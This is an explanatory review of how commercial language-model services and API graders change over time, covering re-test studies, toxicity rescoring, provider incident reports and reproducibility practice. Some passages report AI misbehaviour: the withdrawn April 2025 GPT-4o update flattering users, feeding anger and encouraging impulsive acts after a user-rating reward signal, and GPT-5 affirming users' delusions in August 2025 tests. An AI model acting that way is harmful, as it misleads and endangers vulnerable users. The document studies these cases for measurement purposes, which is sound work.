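*ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found much less change in the same year. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a name whose underlying model can change, on 20 language tasks every month from March to September 2023. The tasks included detecting spam, recognising sarcasm and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 120 month-to-month changes, only 10 were larger than 10%.

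Tu and colleagues also compared their March scores with another team's published scores for the January version of ChatGPT. The score rose on 11 tasks and fell on 9, and the median change was about 3 points. On WNLI, a test of what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 81.69% to 71.83%. They suggest that conversations with users may have taught the model false information. But the two scores match 58 and 51 correct answers out of 71, the size of the public WNLI development set, so the fall is only seven questions and could be chance. A difference in how the two teams ran the tests may also have contributed.

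Tu and colleagues also asked the API the same 1,000 questions every day, with an instruction to explain each answer as if to a five-year-old. The scores stayed level for long stretches but changed abruptly on 24 March and 28 June. The June change came one day after OpenAI switched gpt-3.5-turbo to the June version. The March change has no announced cause, since OpenAI called the June switch the first update to these models. Either another part of the service changed in March, or the way the researchers collected the answers did.

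If the service changed in only two steps, most pairs of neighbouring months had no update between them, so one would expect small monthly changes even if an update has large effects. An average over many months can make a model name that the provider switches to new versions look more stable than it is on the day of a switch.

The scoring also differed from that of Chen and colleagues. Tu and colleagues extracted a label from each answer, corrected some by hand and left out any answer that contained no label. This fairly measures whether the model can still classify text, but it hides two of the largest changes in the GPT-4 study, the extra formatting and the refusals.

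### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is a newer example, in which the testers used the moving name itself, gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI described this name as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. The test measures how a model responds to a user who is slipping into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, plays the user for 20 turns. GPT-5 then grades each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

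The August results came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark run on the endpoint shortly after GPT-5 launched. Kirgis and colleagues reran 14 of its 30 opening prompts in early October. On those 14 prompts, the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

Different people ran the two rounds, so a difference in method could have produced some of the change. This is less likely because the results for chatgpt-4o-latest were roughly equal in both rounds. But that model's behaviour was so overwhelmingly harmful that a moderate difference in method might not have shown in its results.

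The size of the reversal also depends on the grader. Two research assistants graded the October conversations too. They agreed with GPT-5 that there was more helpful than harmful behaviour, but on average they found only about 2.6 times as much (5.05 against 1.95 per turn).

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update that seems a likely cause of the reversal. On 3 October, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. On a set of difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% for the 15 August version to 92.6% for the new one. On a similar set about unhealthy emotional dependence, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The update fits the dates and the type of conversation, and the API name was supposed to refer to ChatGPT's current model, but neither OpenAI nor Kirgis and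 colleagues connect the update to the reversal.

Kirgis and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that the behaviour changed although the version stayed the same, because OpenAI's description of the model name implied that the version behind it would change. Their result still shows how quickly a safety finding can go out of date when the version behind a name changes. Anyone who cited the August result in late October would have described a model that customers of that API no longer received. OpenAI published its own before-and-after figures on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update.

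On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, OpenAI measured an accuracy of 46% for the August version and 44% for the October one, a difference of less than two standard errors. An evaluator who ran only SimpleQA in each wave could have missed the change between the two versions.

Tests through an API may also misrepresent how the chatbot that most people use behaves. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants hold the same kind of conversations on the ChatGPT website. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. It also suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website as through the API. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the other direction, with somewhat more helpful behaviour through the API. A change in the API's score therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equal change in the chatbot.

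### Other recent tests

Running a whole benchmark at short intervals is possible but hard to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a 2025 project that tested five language models on a general benchmark four times a day. It ended after 40 days because of its $5 daily cost.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviews the GPT-4 study, ChatLog, the ChatGPT-5 test and a 2026 study by Naser that traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. He criticises all four for not stating how small a change they could have detected. This matters most for ChatLog, which found little change but may have missed a moderate one. He considers the GPT-4 study's two rates of self-disagreement the closest that published work had come to a null test, which compares a model with itself and should show no difference.

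Many models now reason before they answer, and Kaplan's own experiments suggest that this can affect what a re-test detects. He trained a small open model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and safety got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. With reasoning on, they looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. Kaplan deliberately trained a small model on harmful advice, so a commercial API may not behave the same way after a provider's update. Still, a wave run at only one reasoning setting could miss a change that affects customers who use another. Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off, which means running every question at least twice.

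## Published results that changed when they were re-scored or replicated

Researchers also use commercial APIs to score model-written text for qualities such as rudeness or correctness. If the provider updates the API, the same text can get a different score, and a published comparison may no longer hold.

### Perspective and the scoring of toxic text

The best-documented case is Perspective, a free API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Since 2017 it has scored short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 50 used it to study online discussion.

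Jigsaw retrained its Perspective API without offering fixed versions, and said it couldn't notify users of every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) examined how this affected research by re-scoring old texts with the current API and comparing the new scores with the published ones. The texts were the same, so any difference came from the API.

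Pozzobon and colleagues started with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of its toxicity scale. When Pozzobon's team re-scored the sentences in February 2023, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter, and 48,600 were in the bottom one. The dataset splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, and a prompt counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives it as 49%.

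Many of the changes look like corrections. The prompt "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" went from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02. Several obscene prompts that had scored low in 2020 now scored above 0.5. These are the most extreme cases, and Pozzobon and colleagues didn't check the new scores against human judgements, so they don't prove that the API had become more accurate overall. Even if it had, its new scores would not be comparable with its old ones. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded language keep changing, but they object that users couldn't stay on a particular version or read a list of changes.

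### Old scores mixed with new ones

To test a language model with RealToxicityPrompts, researchers have the model continue each prompt, and then they score the continuations with Perspective. They report the results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many teams get new scores for the continuations but reuse the published scores for the prompts.

Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored stored text from five early models. When they re-scored only the continuations, the models looked less toxic than in the published results. When they re-scored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic again, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old toxic group includes thousands of harmless prompts, like the one about the football club, which seldom lead to toxic continuations and so lower the average.

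The ranking in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford benchmark, also mixed scores from different versions of Perspective, because HELM adds new models over time and scored each model's text only once. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the text of all 37 models. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. For OpenAI's text-curie-001, the share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic). Scores for the most recently added models stayed the same, as expected if updates to Perspective caused the other changes.

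The jump of 12 places covers only 1.7 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts in the test, the standard error of a share near 10% is up to about 1 point, so the order of these models was uncertain from the start. Chance affects all models alike, but Perspective's updates mostly lowered the scores of older text, so HELM's ranking tended to make models that had joined early look worse than later ones.

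The error can be bigger when researchers compare a new method with a published result. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%. This was the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. When the API re-scored the same text a few months after publication, the result was 23.6%. A new method exactly as good as UDDIA would then have scored about 23.6%, and comparing it with the published score would have shown a 9.6-point improvement that didn't exist.

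Write S(A, 1) for the score of system A's text under the first version of the grader, and S(B, 2) for the score of system B's text under the second. Then

S(B, 2) − S(A, 1) = [S(B, 2) − S(A, 2)] + [S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)].

The first bracket is the difference between the two systems under one grader, and the second is the drift in the grader. A researcher can separate them only by re-scoring A's original text. Applying one standard correction to every system wouldn't work, because the drift differs between systems. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored a set of methods, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had before, and a method called DAPT looked less toxic.

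Pozzobon and colleagues could do this study only because other teams had released or shared the text their models generated. They advise researchers to re-score such text before every comparison, and to treat a published score as outdated if the text behind it isn't available. For benchmarks like HELM, they recommend that the organisers re-score a control set of fixed texts whenever they add a model, and re-score every model if the control set's scores have changed.

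### Language models as graders

Many newer benchmarks use a general language model as the grader, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their test of ChatGPT-5. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five version changes in its study made such graders measurably stricter or more lenient when marking essays.

In four of the five cases, updates changed both strictness and agreement with the reference scores. The study's pre-registered prediction was that agreement would stay about the same and only strictness would change. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, kappa rose by 0.025 to 0.059 (a 90% interval). Between 4.5 and 4.6, it fell by 0.090 to 0.128. A newer version is therefore not always a better grader, and an adjustment that works for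 one update may be wrong for the next.

An update can also make a grader nearly useless for choosing between items. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), successive versions of a model scored the same proposals. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, compared with about 70% if the new selection had been random. The new version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, so the choice among most of them depended on how the program broke ties.

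These versions were openly labelled, so the two studies show how much an update can matter but not how often a grader changes without notice. If a grader's name always points to the latest version, the grader can change without the evaluator choosing to update. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free moderation API, a possible replacement for Perspective, is named omni-moderation-latest.

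A control set shows that a grader has changed, but checking whether it still grades well requires a new comparison with human judgements. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends re-testing graders as new versions appear, because access to an old version may end.

### Text labelling over several months

Political scientists use language models to label speeches, manifestos and advertisements, then analyse the labels statistically. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024), in *Replication for Language Models*, ran the same labelling tasks on the same model repeatedly over several months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) report in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that the results varied substantially, which had important effects on later estimates and their statistical significance.

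Barrie and colleagues also gave the work to paid crowd workers in repeated rounds. The language models varied more from round to round than the people did, except for a copy of Llama, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). That copy ran on the researchers' own computer and varied less than the people. No provider could update it, so part of the variation in the commercial models may have come from changes to the services. It could also have come from nondeterminism, which is easier to control in a local installation. Barrie and colleagues recommend open-weight models as the closest available option to exact replication.

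Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think the comparison with people is uneven because it sets several language models against a single pool of crowd workers. Several pools might have varied more. This is a fair objection to the claim that people are steadier than models, but it doesn't explain why one model's labels varied over the months.

They also argue that, because a language model can't be expected to reproduce every label, researchers should run a task several times and report the average and the spread. A replication then succeeds if its score falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. In three runs on political advertisements, the open-weight model Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The standard deviation is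 about 0.001, so a replication would have to score between roughly 0.511 and 0.515. A score of 0.520 would fail, though few users would notice the difference. For a model this consistent, the two-deviation rule is better for detecting change than for testing whether the original finding still holds.

An F1 score can also stay steady while individual labels change, just as accuracy can stay steady when prediction overlap is low. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a few changed labels can shift a statistical estimate if they fall on influential observations. They would therefore set margins both for disagreement on individual items and for the final estimates.

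### When the model is gone

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help in switching to another. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the re-scoring study or use Perspective to evaluate a new model.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check some published figures or to test how closely a replacement matches Perspective. It doesn't cover text that future models will write. It also contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the texts may no longer be available from their original sources. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the labelling guidelines for the training data.

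The same problem arises when the withdrawn model is the one under test. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that neither version of GPT-3.5 from the prime-number study is still available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor could challenge that study by giving the same versions a new set of numbers, but nobody can do this with GPT-3.5 today. Stored answers would let a critic check the scoring but not ask the model a different question.

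Someone who wants to replicate a finding from a retired model has to use a different one, which can change the result. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compares three leading models that followed the same instructions to rate how exposed various jobs are to AI. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. In a later analysis of counties, the estimated effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and not significant with another's. So if a replication with a substitute model fails, the original claim may still have been true of the original model.

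### Open-weight models and commercial products

Researchers can avoid much of this by using open-weight models, because they can keep a copy and run it again years later. Michaelov and colleagues recommend such models whenever a study allows it. They would accept evaluations of a commercial model if the provider let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period and gave credible assurances of both. To their knowledge, no provider does. They also argue that a commercial service may add hidden instructions, filters or web search, so a researcher can't tell how much of an answer comes from the model itself. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, likewise want psychologists to prioritize open models.

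Using open-weight models for text labelling may reduce quality only slightly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera find that open-weight models with 20 to 40 billion parameters often perform well at a reasonable price, and that RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, still beats recent ones on many labelling tasks after training on labelled examples. Researchers have to keep the weights under their own control, though. Higton, Tucker and Barrie warn in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that open weights do not guarantee reproducibility when a service passes requests to different hosts.

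Researchers can answer other questions only by testing the product people use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, reports that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election. A study of a downloadable model would reveal little about what those voters read. If researchers had recorded the chatbots' answers that week, the record would still be useful evidence about the election after the providers had retired the models. Michaelov and colleagues accept this use of commercial models, and also accept using them to show that something is possible. For example, one dangerous answer is enough to show that a product can give dangerous advice, even if the next version doesn't. A mathematical proof from a commercial model also remains useful after the model is retired, because others can check the proof.

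The choice of model should depend on its use. Researchers who need a grader or labeller lose little by choosing a model they can keep, provided it does the job well enough. A study of how a product affects its users has to test that product, and should limit its conclusions to the version and dates tested.

### What a dated claim should state

A claim such as "the API is 81% accurate" is too vague to check. Journals and researchers are starting to agree on what to add. Wulff, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, present a checklist agreed among experts, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera and Pozzobon and colleagues make recommendations of their own. For a commercial API, a complete claim would include these details:

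| Detail | What to state | What it lets a reader find out |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact version, or a moving name and the version behind it, if known | Whether the same model is still available |
| Date | The first and last day of testing | Which later updates or faults could matter |
| Provider | The company that ran the model, and any service that routed the requests | Whose software and chips produced the answers |
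| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, length limit and number of runs | How to repeat the test, and how much results vary by chance |
| Prompts | The full wording, with any examples | Whether a different score could come from a different prompt |
| Stored outputs | Every answer, with its score | Whether a new score reflects the model or the grader |

The date is worth giving even for a fixed snapshot, because the provider can change the software around the model. Michaelov and colleagues note that if the version is unknown, an approximate version and a date at least help readers recognise when they definitely shouldn't assume the same behaviour.

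If an API did the grading, the claim needs the same details for the grader, including its prompt. One way *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates drift in a grader is by keeping the same model but making its instructions stricter, for example by telling it to choose the lower score when it is undecided between two.

The scoring code should be stored with the outputs, since small differences in scoring can make two results incomparable. The RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code doesn't. HELM uses Perspective's score for the first passage the API picks out, whereas RealToxicityPrompts uses the score for the whole text. The test questions should also have a version number. Hartmann and colleagues cite the example of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, whose contributors raise a task's version number whenever a change breaks comparison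 with earlier results.

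## What providers' incident reports say about causes

Outside tests can show that a service changed, but seldom why. Providers are better placed to know, and some have published explanations after customers complained. The most detailed, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), describes three faults that made several Claude models give worse answers in August and early September, although Anthropic had not replaced the models.

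### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access through its own API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

The trouble began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started mistakenly sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, of up to a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

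Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the previous one, so some users got a string of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30).

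On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault arose in the step that picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software chooses at random among the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) ran some operations in 32-bit numbers to save time. Operations that should have identified the same token as most likely could therefore identify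 different ones, and the software would leave that token off the list. Anthropic added a workaround.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code, fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations.

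Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 95%, "Lyon" 3% and all other tokens 2%. If an error removes "Paris" from the candidates, the model will answer "Lyon" about 60% of the time, and always at a temperature of zero. This effect is much larger than that of the rounding differences behind ordinary nondeterminism. The error was also intermittent. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

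Anthropic confirmed this bug only for Claude Haiku 3.5, but suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Neither TPU fault affected customers of Bedrock or Vertex AI. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. An evaluator who tested Claude only through Vertex AI would have found almost nothing wrong, so a result from one endpoint may not hold for another that offers the same model.

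### Why a benchmark can miss a serving fault

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tries them on a small group first. It gives several reasons why this process failed. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the benchmarks didn't show the problems that users saw. The company relied too much on noisy evaluations and didn't run them continuously on the systems that served customers. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with that day's routing change.

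The fault was also hard to detect because it affected so few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 1,000 questions contains about eight affected ones. Even if all eight answers went from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. For a model that normally gets 80% right, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

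Asking the same questions before and after removes the variation that comes from choosing different questions, but nondeterminism can still change the score. Suppose the model is unchanged, but 50 of the 1,000 answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, equally often in each direction. The number of right answers then typically moves by about seven (the square root of 50), so a loss of eight would not be unusual.

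In the worst hour, about 160 of the 1,000 questions would have been misrouted. If misrouting had made a quarter of the otherwise correct answers to those questions wrong, accuracy would have fallen by about 3 percentage points. The evaluator would have seen this drop only by running the test during that hour.

A test for a specific symptom can be much more sensitive than an accuracy score. A model that is working correctly almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer, so even a few cases among thousands of answers point to a fault. After the incident, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. But a symptom check works only for faults that someone has thought of, and the misrouted requests caused no such obvious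 symptom.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code sends requests to a Claude model on the user's behalf. It adds its own settings, the session history and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). A change in any of these can make the product worse even if the API works as before.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about quality to three changes, which affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API.

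On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because reasoning at high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

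The next change, on 26 March, affected the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally sends back with each request so that the model has a record of why it made its previous choices. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn. Claude continued working but increasingly lacked the reasons for its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

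On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on 20 April.

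More test questions would have helped detect the small drop caused by the length limit, but not the deleted reasoning. That bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a benchmark that runs each task straight through would never trigger it. Anthropic adds that two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, hid the bug from its staff, who often used a different version of the program from the one customers had. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

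An evaluator who sent fixed questions to the API throughout those weeks, and specified the effort level in each request, should have found no change from these causes. That result would have been correct for the API but misleading for users of Claude Code. Conversely, someone who tested Claude Code in March might have blamed the model for a change in the program. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* objected that changing a system prompt after publishing benchmarks made with an older one "feels deceptive", and wanted the company at least to tell users.

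### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A provider can also release a newly trained version of a model under the old name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model update increased sycophancy. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new signal and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy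 in check.

The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the quality that had changed, so the update would probably have passed a larger version of the same tests too.

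By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within about five days, users had the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. A monthly test had roughly a one-in-six chance of falling within those five days. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, but has since promised to announce even small updates.

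### Dated names that Google redirected

Customers can normally avoid such updates by requesting a dated version, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro previews show that a date in the name is not always enough. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on 4 April 2025. On 6 May, it released a newer preview, 05-06, and began sending requests for the older name to the newer model. In Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) presented this as a convenience that required "no action" from customers who wanted the improved version. On 26 June, according to Google's release notes, both dated names began to lead to the stable model, gemini-2.5-pro, so the 03-25 name had referred to three models in less than three months.

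Developers protested in a Google forum thread titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. They accepted that Google's terms let it change or remove previews without notice, but argued that Google promises a fixed version when it puts a date in a model's name. A few disagreed, pointing out that Google had never described a preview as stable or fit for production. The terms support Google, but a date that doesn't identify the version seems of little use to customers. One developer would rather have had the endpoint go offline than spend hours working out why an application was behaving differently.

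One developer posted an API response in which the "model_version" field contained the name of the 05-06 model, although the request had asked for 03-25. An evaluator who stores this field can detect a redirect at no extra cost, as long as the provider fills it in correctly.

The redirect also made published results harder to interpret. A developer wrote in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that the original model had scored 90% on a test of how well models remember long stories, with texts of 120,000 tokens. After the redirect, the scores listed for 03-25 and 05-06 were nearly identical, while an experimental model name that still pointed to the March model kept the higher score. Developers also reported that the team behind Aider, a coding benchmark, had found a mistake in its cost figure for the March model and could no longer rerun the test to correct it.

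The developers then found that the March model was still available on Vertex AI, Google's other service. When they compared the two dated names there, the answers, token counts and logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens) were clearly different. So the same dated name led to different models on two Google services.

Google has since given more notice. On 26 February 2026, it announced that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on 9 March. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, it told customers to move to the newer model to avoid disruption. On 9 March, Google pointed the old name to the newer model, although its instructions had sounded as if the old name would stop working.

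A service can also send individual requests to a different model. When safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the service sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on a test called Agents' Last Exam, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. The score may therefore change if Anthropic adjusts the filters, even if both models stay the same.

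### What status pages record

Providers' status pages list many shorter incidents, usually with little explanation. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident for GPT-6.1 Sol that affected three parts of its API. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) gives no cause, only "a potential issue" under investigation. Providers also use "degraded performance" for problems other than worse answers, so the title doesn't establish that answers got worse. In OpenAI's *We're seeing elevated latency, timeouts, and interrupted streaming* (2026), a notice from July, the phrase meant slow or interrupted answers. In Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6474* (2026), a copy of an August notice from Anthropic, it meant more failed requests to Claude Opus 5. Counting notices that use the phrase would therefore overstate how often answers get worse.

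A few notices explicitly describe a drop in quality. IsDown's *Outage in Claude AI* (2025) reproduces one in which Anthropic said that a small fraction of answers from Haiku 4.5 had been degraded for about 20 hours on 3 and 4 November 2025. *Incident History*, a copy of Anthropic's status record, includes another from 22 and 23 April 2026. For nearly ten hours, the API returned worse answers to some requests for structured outputs, which have to follow a format that the customer specifies. That same week, Anthropic said that its API was unaffected by the Claude Code faults, which were separate from this incident.

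Similar mistakes can have very different symptoms. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) explains that in January 2026, mismatched server settings led the company's software to overload some servers. Requests failed for about two hours in total, which any test program would have detected. The requests misrouted in August 2025 instead returned normal-looking answers, and that fault lasted for weeks.

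Evaluators should check the status page for the days of each wave and repeat any wave that overlapped with a quality incident. A status page that lists no incidents is weaker evidence, because a provider can't post a notice until it knows about the fault.

### The causes compared

These cases fall into five groups, which differ in how long they last and in what an outside test would find.

| Cause | Example | Duration | What an outside test would find |
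|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | About 5 days | A large change on a test of sycophancy, perhaps none on a test of knowledge |
| Redirected name | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, from May 2025 | Until Google retired the name | A lasting change, with the new model's name in the response |
| Serving fault | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, August–September 2025 | About 6 weeks | Worse answers to a small share of requests |
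| Changed default | Lower effort in Claude Code, March–April 2026 | 34 days | A change in the product, but none in an API test with a stated effort level |
| Changed system prompt | Length limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | 4 days | A small change in the product, but none in the API |

The deleted reasoning in Claude Code was a programming fault too, but in the product rather than on the servers.

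Customers can protect themselves against some of these causes, though none of the following steps prevents a serving fault. Requesting a fixed snapshot avoids new weights and redirected names, if the provider keeps its promise not to change the snapshot. Stating every setting in the request protects against changes to the defaults. API customers who write their own system prompt know when it changes, but users of a finished product depend on the provider to tell them.

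The published cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because providers choose what to disclose. Anthropic says it doesn't typically share this much technical detail. It wrote both of its long reports after users had complained for weeks. A fault that makes answers slightly worse for everyone may never draw enough complaints to prompt a report. Comparing companies by their number of published incidents would also be unfair to those that disclose more.

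An honest investigation can also miss a cause. In the autumn of 2025, after users complained that OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had got worse, OpenAI gave a group of engineers a week to look for causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small faults but no single large one. Some older chips gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, but according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer's account, they missed a fault introduced in version 0.43. The developer reported it with a reproduction and benchmarks in January 2026, more than three months after that version was released.

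### Do providers cut quality to save computing power?

Many users suspect that providers secretly make their models worse when computing power is short. Developers raised this suspicion about the Gemini redirect, and in the spring of 2026 many people accused Anthropic of doing it.

The users' evidence was circumstantial. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that demand for Claude had soared, the service had suffered several outages, and Anthropic had tightened usage limits at busy hours. The company had also announced fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals. An internal OpenAI memo claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, but OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source. Lower reasoning effort saves computing power because the model writes fewer tokens.

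The most detailed evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that from late February into early March, Claude began to read fewer files before editing, make more mistakes and need more correction. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data. He said Anthropic had stopped showing the model's full reasoning but had not reduced how much it reasoned.

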